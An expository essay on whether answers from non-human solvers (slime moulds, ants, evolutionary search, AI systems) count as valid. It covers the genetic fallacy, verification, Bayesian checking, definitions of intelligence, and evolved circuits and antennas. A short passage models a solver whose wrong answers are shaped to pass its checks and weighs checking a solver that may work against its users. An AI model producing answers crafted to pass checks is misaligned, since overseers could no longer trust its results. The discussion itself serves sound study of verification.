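# Whether solutions produced by animals, evolution and machines should count as valid answers to human problems

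## What it means to judge a solution without regard to who produced it

Many of the answers people now use did not come from a person reasoning through a problem. Slime moulds have grown networks that resemble railway maps. Engineers have built antennas shaped by simulated evolution, in which a computer varies and selects candidate designs over many generations. AI systems write software, suggest drugs and prove theorems. Deciding whether to accept such answers raises an old question in the philosophy of science: does it matter where an answer came from, or only whether it is good?

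A *solver* is whatever produces a proposed solution: a person, an organism, an evolutionary process or a machine. A solver need not have a mind, so a judge can assess a slime mould's network without first settling whether slime moulds are intelligent. A *specification* is the set of stated conditions that an answer must meet to count as solving the problem. A *valid solution* is an answer that meets a specification that captures what people wanted. An answer can be valid even if people disagree about who deserves credit for it or who should be held responsible if someone misuses it.

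A solution can meet the stated conditions without giving people what they wanted. Suppose a teacher asks for two whole numbers whose product is 8,051. The pair 1 and 8,051 meets the condition but is useless to anyone who wanted the number broken into smaller factors. A *specification gap* is the difference between the stated conditions and what people wanted. Here the teacher can close it by adding that both numbers must be greater than 1. The gap is harder to close for a transport network or a medicine, because people want many things from each and rarely write them all down.

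### The genetic fallacy

Logicians call the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy ("genetic" refers to genesis, not genes). The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of opposing smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them. There is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, so the history of the bans is irrelevant to whether they are a good idea.

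Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the usual reason for treating arguments that judge a claim by its origin as mistakes. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true or false depending on where the cat is, regardless of whether a priest or a convict holds it, or whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head. Klement also found that textbooks disagree about how far the fallacy extends. Some apply the term only to rejecting a claim because of its source, while others also apply it to accepting one. The wider reading seems more consistent, since an irrelevant origin cannot help a claim any more than it can hurt it. For example, one traveller might trust a route because a computer calculated it, and another might distrust it for the same reason. If neither has looked at the route or knows how often the computer gets routes right, they have made the same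 mistake.

Popper (1960), in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, argued that people mistakenly judge statements by their origin because they confuse statements with words. The origin of a word does bear on its meaning, because speakers settled on a convention and then taught it to others. The truth of a factual statement does not depend on its origin in this way. The statement may have been false when first made, and even an authority on the subject can get it wrong; Popper's example is a person who is mistaken about his own age.

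A solution's origin can still matter in some cases. *Genetic Fallacy*, a LibreTexts textbook entry, defines the fallacy as criticizing the source of a claim when that criticism is irrelevant to the claim. The hard part is deciding when such criticism is relevant.

### Discovery and justification

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied the terms that most later writers have used. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating, and often skips whole groups of steps that a complete argument would need. A mathematician may find a theorem in one way and present it to colleagues in another. Reichenbach called the finding the "context of discovery" and the reasoned presentation the "context of justification". He argued that the theory of knowledge deals with an orderly reconstruction of the reasoning, while the actual mental process is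 a subject for psychology.

Karl Popper had made a similar distinction in 1934. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he said that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question for psychology. He thought logic applied only afterwards, when people ask whether they can test the idea and whether it contradicts other statements.

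Reichenbach wrote the book in exile from Germany. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction was partly meant to deny any difference between "Jewish and Aryan science". If the characteristics of the person who proposes a hypothesis have no bearing on its validity, then neither does that person's being Jewish. This is a conjecture about Reichenbach's motives, but it does show the harm that judging by source can do.

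Justification in this sense is a public activity. Richardson (2006), in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, notes that Reichenbach was fond of the word "control", which carries the sense of the German *kontrollieren*, to check. One of Reichenbach's examples is an engineer who sees an unexpected rise of current in a vacuum tube. He does not believe the effect at first, so he checks the wires and batteries, then swaps in a tube whose behaviour he already knows to see whether the apparatus gives the usual result. Anyone with the same equipment could run these checks.

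The line between the contexts of discovery and justification has never been clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon and Newton described methods that were supposed to both produce new knowledge and justify it. After Thomas Kuhn's work on the history of science, some scholars rejected the distinction. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that it has no single meaning, and that even Reichenbach's own version differs from the one later philosophers attribute to him. Aufrecht takes from other scholars a simpler distinction that survives these disputes fairly well, between how someone came to accept a claim and whether the claim is justified. This distinction is enough for judging solutions, but it leaves open whether knowing how someone came to accept a claim can sometimes help show whether it is justified.

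Popper (1968) extended the argument to a machine in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. He imagined a computer that prints the fullest tables of logarithms ever made, to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the tables, but no one ever looks at most of the figures. Popper held that every figure still contains what he called objective knowledge. He compared theories and books with wasps' nests and spiders' webs, which a biologist can study as structures, apart from the behaviour that built them. He thought we learn more about how something is made by studying the product than we learn about the product by studying how it is made.

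Popper accepted that objective knowledge in this sense may be false. Someone who wants to use the 37th decimal of a logarithm calculated by a computer still has to check whether it is correct.

### Finding an answer and checking it

People can solve the earlier problem of finding two factors of 8,051, both greater than 1, in different ways. A person who tries the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will fail 22 times before finding that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A quicker person may notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A third may guess the factors.

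Checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 works the same way no matter who or what found the factors. Since 83 × 100 is 8,300, subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8,051. With larger numbers, finding the factors becomes far harder than checking them. An ordinary computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method that would let ordinary computers recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product in any practical time.

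How easy a claim is to check depends on the particular claim, however, and a small change can make it hard to check. The claim that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself is true, but a reader with pencil and paper cannot confirm it with a single multiplication. The plain method is to rule out all 24 primes up to 89, though mathematicians know faster tests. It is often easy to check that a proposed solution works, but often hard to check that no solution exists or that a proposed one is the best possible.

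*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) applies Reichenbach's distinction to research by AI systems. In one collaboration on knots, neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures, and human mathematicians then proved theorems. The networks' reasoning was *opaque*, meaning that no person could follow its relevant steps, but this did not matter because the proofs established the results. Protein structures are a harder case because AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted about 200 million of them, far more than laboratories can test. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from one family of receptors. AlphaFold 3 got the overall architecture right but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to the receptors, an error that a biologist who checked only the overall shape would miss.

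Mo calls the distance between what science produces and what people can verify the "verification gap", and estimates that AI agents could widen it by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. A widening gap is more plausible than an increase of this size. The estimate deserves little weight because Mo extrapolates from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, not the amount of work that needs checking, and assumes that human capacity to check stays constant.

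### Why an impartial judge may still ask about the source

*Genetic Fallacy*, an entry on Fallacy Files, a website about logical errors, distinguishes argument from testimony. A known liar's dishonesty is irrelevant to whether his argument is valid, but it is a good reason to give his testimony little credit. A proposed pair of factors for a number is like an argument because it contains everything needed to check it. A bare recommendation ("use this compound") is closer to testimony. Most answers to practical problems fall between the two, since a judge can examine some of the evidence but has to take the rest on trust.

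Popper allowed for judging a solution without regard to who produced it. The first thesis in *Karl Popper's nine theses concerning epistemology*, a list that a website on his philosophy posted in 2010, is that every source is welcome but none is exempt from criticism. It adds that we usually examine the facts themselves rather than the sources of our information, "except in history". History is presumably an exception because nobody can go back and observe the events.

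A calculation makes the point more exact. The figures are invented. Suppose that a check passes 95% of valid answers and also, by mistake, 10% of invalid ones. A solver submits 2,000 answers, half of them valid. Of the 1,000 valid answers 950 pass, and so do 100 of the 1,000 invalid ones. That makes 1,050 passes, of which 950 are valid, or about 90%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

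P(valid, given a pass) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

*p* is the share of the solver's answers that are valid, and *f* is the share of its invalid answers that pass. The table adds two other solvers, each with 2,000 answers that go through the same check.

| Solver | Valid answers that pass | Invalid answers that pass | Chance that a passed answer is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of answers valid, ordinary mistakes | 950 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | about 90% |
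| One answer in 20 valid, ordinary mistakes | 95 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | about 33% |
| Half of answers valid, mistakes shaped to pass | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | about 61% |

A judge who accepts the weak solver's answers whenever they pass the check will be wrong two times in three, even though the check looked quite good. This is partly because most problems have many possible answers and few good ones, so a haphazard solver will nearly always be wrong. Klement points out that learning that a belief came from a haphazard process does not normally show that the belief is false, since even a magic eight-ball is right about half the time, but that rate applies to yes-or-no questions. He touches on the same point when he lists, among his rare exceptions, an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions.

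The last row of the table is more troubling. The solver there is right exactly as often as the one in the first row, so the problem doesn't show in its track record, but 60% of its wrong answers pass the check, instead of 10%. A dishonest contractor who knows what the inspector looks at would produce this pattern. A search procedure with no intentions could also produce it by generating thousands of candidates and keeping those that score best on the check, since some will score well because the check misses their flaws.

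Better checking makes the source matter less. If the check passed only one invalid answer in 1,000, a passed answer from the weak solver would be valid about 98% of the time. If it passed none, *f* would be zero and the solver's record would drop out of the formula, which is very nearly the case with 83 × 97. A second check of the same quality also helps, raising the weak solver's figure from 33% to about 83%, but only if the two checks make their errors independently. If the second check passes all the wrong answers that the first one passed, it adds nothing.

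The formula has no term for being human. A person whose answers are valid one time in 20 gets the same 33% as a machine with that record. An impartial judge can therefore ask about the source without committing the genetic fallacy, provided the judge asks about every solver how often its answers are valid and how often its wrong answers pass the check. Knowing only that a machine produced an answer is at best a crude substitute for that information.

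The information may be harder to get for some solvers than for others. Mo argues that we accept human explanations, which are also imperfect, because people have reputations to lose, face sanctions for misconduct and can answer follow-up questions, and that AI agents offer no equivalent. Mo proposes recording what the agents do as they do it. The case for such records is fairly strong. According to Mo, when Luo and colleagues evaluated two automated research systems, they needed the logs and the code to detect faults, such as favourable choices of test data, that readers of the finished paper could easily miss. But Mo perhaps draws too sharp a contrast with people. The companies that build AI systems also have reputations to lose, and a developer can test a machine on thousands of problems with known answers, far more than anyone would use to test a colleague.

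### Five positions

There are five common positions on how much a judge should demand before accepting an answer from an unfamiliar solver. A person may hold one of them for bridges and another for medicines.

On the simplest view, once a solution meets the specification, facts about who or what produced it give no further reason to accept or reject it.

Others would accept an answer from a solver with a good track record on similar problems, even if nobody can follow how it reached the answer. This position is related to reliabilism, the philosophical view that a reliable process can justify a belief.

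A more demanding view is that someone must be able to explain why a solution works before anyone is entitled to rely on it, even if it has passed tests.

Some writers worry most about a solver that may be working against the people it serves. They would check its answers more strictly and design the checks assuming that its wrong answers will look right.

Some people hold that certain problems have no outside check. If residents disagree about what a shared park is for, only they can settle whether a proposed plan is a solution.

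## A slime mould that reproduces a rail network, and what counts as intelligence

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell with no brain or nerves that can spread over many centimetres in search of food. It grows as a continuous sheet, which thins out behind the advancing edge into a network of tubes linking the pieces of food.

A railway also has to link scattered places. A network with few links is cheap, but journeys are roundabout and one blocked line can cut off a town. Extra links help with both problems but cost money. In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) gave the slime mould the same region to connect as the railway around Tokyo, and compared the two networks.

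### The experiment

The arena was 17 cm wide, with an edge that followed the Pacific coast. The researchers placed 36 pieces of food, which Science News (2010) reported were oat flakes, at the positions of the region's cities and put a small piece of slime mould at Tokyo. The mould spread over much of the land and reached the food, and within about a day it had thinned to a limited set of thick tubes.

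In some runs the researchers used light to represent terrain. *Physarum* avoids bright light, so they lit the sea, lakes and high ground more brightly than the low ground. The resulting networks looked more like the real railway.

The researchers measured each network against the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of direct links that joins all the cities. This tree is also the most fragile option, because breaking any one link splits it in two.

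| Measure | Railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length (tree = 1) | about 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
| Average shortest distance between cities (tree = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Single breaks that cut off part of the network | 4% | 14 ± 4% with the light, 20 ± 13% without |

The slime mould's network and the railway are nearly the same in length and travel distance. Tero and colleagues describe the railway's resistance to breaks as marginally better, which seems to understate its advantage. Even with the light, a random break was more than three times as likely to cut off part of the slime mould's network as part of the railway.

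The resemblance to the railway is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. The researchers note that most transport networks grew up without clear overall design principles, so a network could look like Tokyo's and share its faults. The slime mould also produced a range of different networks when they repeated the experiment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the blog post *Slime mould simulates railway network* (2010), called the work a very interesting example but cautioned that it was only one, relatively simple example. She did not think it obvious that the method would work as well for other transport networks.

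### How the tubes thicken and shrink

Tero and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how the slime mould does this. It starts with a fine mesh of thin tubes covering the whole map. The flow *Q* through the tube between two junctions, *i* and *j*, is

*Q* = *D*(*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*) / *L*

*L* is the length of the tube, *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the pressures at its two ends, and *D* is its conductivity, meaning how easily fluid passes through it. More fluid flows if the pressure difference is larger, the tube is shorter or the conductivity is higher. Conductivity rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide conducts 16 times as well.

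At each step the computer picks two food sources at random. It pumps a fixed amount of fluid, *I₀*, in at one and takes the same amount out at the other. At every other junction, as much fluid must leave as arrives, and this requirement is enough to work out the flow in every tube. The conductivities then change according to

d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*|^γ / (1 + |*Q*|^γ) − *D*

The first term makes a tube widen when fluid flows through it in either direction. The second makes it shrink all the time, so a tube with no flow gradually disappears. The number γ sets how strongly the rule favours tubes with more flow. If γ is 1.8, a tube whose flow stays at 1 settles at a conductivity of 0.5, while a tube with a tenth of that flow settles at about 0.016, roughly a thirtieth as much. Fluid then shifts to the wider tube, and the narrower one shrinks further. If γ is 1.15 instead, the tube with less flow keeps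 roughly an eighth of the other's conductivity, which helps explain why more side routes survive at low values of γ.

Each tube in the model responds only to its own flow, and no part of the model represents the whole network. Even so, with *I₀* at 0.20 and γ at 1.15, the model produced a network that closely resembled the Tokyo railway. The researchers selected these values, so the match shows that the model can produce such a network but not that it would have predicted one.

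With different values (*I₀* at 2 and γ at 1.8), the model did better than the railway on one measure. This measure is the share of single breaks that leave a network in one piece, divided by the network's length relative to the tree. The railway and the slime mould both scored about 0.5, and the model scored 0.7 with almost the same travel distances. The share cannot exceed 1, so the model's network was at most about 1.43 times as long as the tree, and so at least a fifth shorter than the railway.

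The measure covers only single breaks, which makes it a good example of a specification gap. The researchers point out that the real railway's extra length would help it withstand several failures at once. An engineer who treated the ratio as the whole specification would choose the model's network, which might cope worse than the real one if a storm closed two lines.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

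The Tokyo experiment compared an organism's network with one that people had built over many decades for other reasons. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) compared ants and people more directly by giving them the same puzzle at different sizes. The solver had to move a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits only if the solver turns it in a particular, rather indirect sequence, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

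According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, while the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. The researchers told some human groups not to speak or gesture and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses, to limit their communication mostly to pulling on the load, much as ants do.

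Ants did better in larger groups, while people did worse in silent groups than alone. In *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, the blogger Marco Giancotti gives approximate success rates from the paper. Very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always did, given enough tries. Single people solved it in under 13 attempts about 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for silent groups and 75% for groups that could talk. Talking groups thus did only a little better than single people, and the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they performed as well as their average member.

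Dreyer and colleagues report that people did better than the ants on average, and that only the best ant groups outperformed the worst human ones. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person has an easier time with the puzzle than a big group of ants.

The ants improved without any ant working out the puzzle. In the researchers' computer model, which Giancotti describes, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. With seven ants the load lurches, because each newcomer can change its course. With 80 it keeps going, slides along walls and eventually reaches an opening. The load's steady motion acts as a short-term memory, though no single ant remembers the route. The same laboratory found something similar outside the maze. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) report in *Ants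 engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* that some ants remove debris from the path ahead of a moving load, and that they can do so without having encountered the load.

### Whether the organism or the experimenters solved the problem

One might object that the experimenters solved the problem when they set it up. Tero and colleagues chose the cities, drew the coast, decided where to shine the light and picked the three measures. The slime mould was feeding, and it counted as a railway planner only because people read the food as cities and the tubes as lines.

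The ants' goal was even less related to the problem people wanted solved. They pulled the T towards their nest because it smelled of food, but it was 3D-printed and inedible, so a group that got it through both slits met the experimenters' specification without gaining anything for itself.

The experimenters also choose problems to suit the solver, and would not give a slime mould a number to factorise. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a review of research on things that move themselves, recommends that puzzles for comparing individuals with groups should be natural and ecologically relevant to the animals. This is sensible experimental design, but it means that success partly reflects the experimenter's choice of a suitable puzzle.

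Still, posing a problem is different from solving it. The researchers supplied the positions of the cities, but nothing in the arena marked where the tubes should run. The objection would succeed if they had laid food along the routes. A teacher who sets an exam question has not answered it, even if they chose one the student could probably manage.

A solution can be useful whether or not its source deserves credit for it. A soap film is a simpler example than the slime mould. If someone joins two glass plates with pins and dips them in soapy water, the film between the plates contracts into a short network linking the pins. Few people would say that the soap solved anything, but an engineer could still use the network. The engineer would need to measure it first, because a soap film can settle into a layout that is short but not the shortest.

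### Defining intelligence without reference to people

If intelligence means a general ability, it still matters whether a slime mould is intelligent, because the answer affects how far we can trust it with new problems based on its past results. Good results on Tokyo's rail network are a much stronger reason to trust a general problem-solver with Madrid's, and perhaps with water pipes, than to trust a system that can do only one thing.

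Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define such an ability for any system whatever. They collected definitions by psychologists and took from them a common core: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^{−K(μ)} V_μ^π

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
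- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The symbol Σ means that the formula adds up a term for every one of them.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
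- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent that collects a tenth of the available reward in the simpler one therefore adds about 100 times as much to its score as an agent that collects all of it in the more complex one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because chess is fairly complex and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would rank below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

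They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because different weights could change the ranking. In practice, nobody can compute *K* exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward.

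François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Skill is only the output of this process. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this definition roughly as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed.

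The ants would score poorly by this standard. Dreyer and colleagues assume that ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the puzzle, so the ants' success comes mostly from evolution rather than learning. A person who has never seen the T and works out how to turn it would score far higher. Chollet's definition still depends partly on people, however, because he thinks general AI should be compared with human intelligence and start from similar basic knowledge.

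*A Matter of Time* (2026) adapts Chollet's measure to living things. It divides the competence a system gains by the data, energy, development and time the system uses, then multiplies the result by how well the system keeps itself going. The reasoning is that a computer program can learn a benchmark designed by people without having anything at stake, whereas an organism has to find out what its problems are and stay alive while it deals with them. A slime mould does this when it forages, but the rail network was a problem that people set for it.

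The biologist Michael Levin applies the language of problem-solving to cells and tissues. In a 2012 experiment from his laboratory, tadpoles whose facial parts started in the wrong places still developed largely normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths to roughly where they belonged. Levin sees this as reaching a goal from an unfamiliar starting point. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) proposes a framework for studying minds regardless of their origin or how they work inside, including engineered ones with no evolutionary history to explain their abilities.

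The philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested in 1984 that people should stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He described a "space of possible minds" with many divisions, so that two systems can differ in several respects without one having more mind than the other. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these respects for AI systems. A system may have greater abilities than people, different goals, or ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. The paper argues that a system may also use distinctions for which people have no concept, though it treats this as a question for experiments. Only this last difference would prevent a person from following the system's reasoning even in principle, and the person could still measure the length of a rail network that such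 reasoning produced.

### Whether these definitions are too generous

If intelligence is just success at reaching goals, then a thermostat seems to have some, and perhaps so does a river that reaches the sea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions of general AI may likewise be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. It also warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow, tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that it measures only skill at those puzzles.

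A study of elephants shows that meeting a loose definition of intelligence can be uninformative. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* uses a definition of collective intelligence under which a group need only do better than an individual, whether or not its members understand the task. The elephants had to cover both ends of a forked tube. Pairs met the definition by succeeding 60.1% of the time, compared with the 50% that a single elephant would manage by chance. But even the best-coordinated pair covered both ends in only 57.2% of trials, and the researchers found the results difficult to interpret.

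Defenders of broad definitions can reply that intelligence comes in degrees. A thermostat would get a tiny score on Legg and Hutter's measure because it does one thing, and this is no stranger than saying that a pebble has a little gravity. Levin's reply is to ask what it takes to change a system's behaviour. Someone has to alter a clock's parts to change what it does. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. People can then test the claim that a tissue is a problem-solver by seeing whether they can influence it through its goals instead of rebuilding it piece by piece.

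In 1890 the American psychologist William James proposed a test of intelligence based on whether something can find another way to its goal when the direct one is blocked. Iron filings drawn to a magnet fail because they just press against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo finds a way around a wall between him and Juliet. The slime mould passes to some extent, since it built different routes when the researchers shone light on the areas representing mountains. But a river also flows around a rock, so the test gives no sharp boundary.

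The reply that intelligence comes in degrees is fairly convincing, but if almost everything has some intelligence, calling a solver intelligent gives a judge very little information. The judge needs to know how wide a range of problems the solver can handle, and the evidence for the slime mould is still narrow.

### Whether the solver has to understand

Someone might still think that a real solution has to come from a solver that understands the problem. The best-known argument about machines and understanding is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to match the shapes and pass back other shapes, producing replies that read like a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person does not understand a word, that a computer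 running a program is in the same position, and that running the right program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Some critics answer that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics were not persuaded, because they think the memorised rules might support an understanding that the person cannot access. The two sides disagree about whether understanding requires anything more than the right organisation.

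Daniel Dennett, one of those critics, later used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that do not depend on knowing what one is doing. Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and a calculator adds without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought that evolution had produced such abilities long before anything could understand them, and that comprehension is itself built up gradually from simpler competences. Giancotti applies the phrase to the ants, and it fits them well.

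Searle and Dennett's deep disagreement about minds has little direct effect on whether an answer is valid. Searle's argument depends on the room's replies being good, since replies full of mistakes would show nothing about whether good performance proves understanding. Legg and Hutter hold that understanding and consciousness matter to their measure only if they affect performance somewhere, in which case the measure will already reflect them. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and do not care how it works as long as it works in a huge range of situations.

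This answer is sound for a measure that covers every possible environment, but a judge sees only a sample of them. A look-up table and a general method can give identical answers to 1,000 test questions and then differ on the next one, if it is missing from the table. Legg and Hutter similarly note that a sequence can pass every test of randomness that people have devised and still contain a hidden pattern. Evidence that a solver understands, or at least uses a general method, can therefore be a reason to expect its answers to hold up on new problems. Such evidence supports an answer in the same way as a good track record, and may be unnecessary when the answer can be checked directly.

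Understanding can also help when the specification is wrong. A human planner connecting 36 cities would probably ask how many people travel between them. The slime mould could not ask, so its network could reflect passenger numbers only if the researchers built them into the arena. They did something similar in their computer model by giving Tokyo seven food sources instead of one.

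## Circuits and antennas that no engineer designed

Engineers who let a computer search for a design have a similar problem to the slime mould researchers, because the search selects designs only by the score they define.

Evolutionary search imitates animal breeding. Engineers encode each possible design as a string of digits, and the computer then works through these steps:

1. It creates a population of random designs.
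2. It tests each design and gives it a score, using a formula called the fitness function.
3. It picks parents for the next generation, favouring designs with high scores.
4. It copies the parents, often combining parts of two of them, and changes a few digits at random.
5. It returns to step 2 and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

Nobody has to know in advance what a good design looks like or why it works. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the fitness function, the formula that scores each design, to a horse breeder who breeds the fastest horses together. But a breeder can leave out the fastest horse if it is vicious, whereas a formula that measures only speed will always give that horse the highest score.

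### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit that he evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer could rewrite. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what the cells there did. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

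This would be easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts at least a tenth of a millisecond. Many people thought the cells could not measure such long periods by themselves.

Each generation had 50 circuits. The computer loaded them onto the chip one at a time, played each one ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and recorded the output. The score was essentially

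score = |*k₁A₁* − *k₂A₁₀*|

*A₁* and *A₁₀* are the average outputs for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, and *k₁* and *k₂* are constants that differ by less than 1%. Without this small difference, circuits that just copied their input to their output scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method had also failed because it recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so it gave no credit for small improvements.

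The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best one switched cleanly between the two voltages. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks, mostly for about 250,000 five-second tests.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing their outputs at a constant value one at a time and keeping each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Several of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

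The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker to the wrong voltage. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

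The failures were therefore easy to repair, but a customer who installed the circuit in a warm cabinet would not have known it needed repairing. Thompson explains that ordinary circuits are less fragile because engineers divide them into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another, to make the behaviour of the whole predictable. These restrictions rule out some efficient designs. His search had no such restrictions, so the circuit could depend on anything that stayed the same during the tests, including room temperature. He proposed running future searches on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one set of conditions would score badly.

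### An antenna that flew in space

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three small satellites. Lohn, Hornby and Linden, in *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, set out the requirements, which were much more detailed than Thompson's:

- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across.
- Over a wide band of directions, 40° to 80° from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that spreads its power evenly.
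- It had to reflect very little power back towards the transmitter. The limit works out at just under 1% at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency.

People chose a wire antenna with four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next, and left the shape of the arms to the search. One version of the search allowed the wires to branch and another did not. The team built the best antenna from each, and both performed about as well as the one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The evolved designs were quick to produce. The first took about ten hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

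The speed soon became useful, because the mission's requirements changed during the antennas' flight tests, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document. The first designs suited requirements that no longer applied. The team changed little apart from the fitness functions, and within a month it had evolved, built and tested two new antennas. One of these designs flew when NASA launched the satellites on 22 March 2006.

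Thompson's circuit and the antenna came from similar searches, but the antenna also had to pass physical tests that were separate from its score in the search. That search used simulations, which usually replace the spacecraft with a simpler metal surface to save computing time. An antenna that scored well only because of this simplification would probably have failed the physical tests. Thompson tested his circuits on the same piece of silicon throughout his search, so he didn't discover that they depended on it until he moved one elsewhere.

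### Radio circuits designed with neural networks

Engineers now often train a neural network to replace the slow simulator, which lets a search try far more designs. A Princeton group led by Kaushik Sengupta uses deep learning to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. In *Nature Communications*, Karahan and colleagues from the group describe a system that designs both the metal structures and the circuits around them. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the system does in hours what used to take weeks of skilled work. The structures look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in a release that Wireless Design Online (2025) carried.

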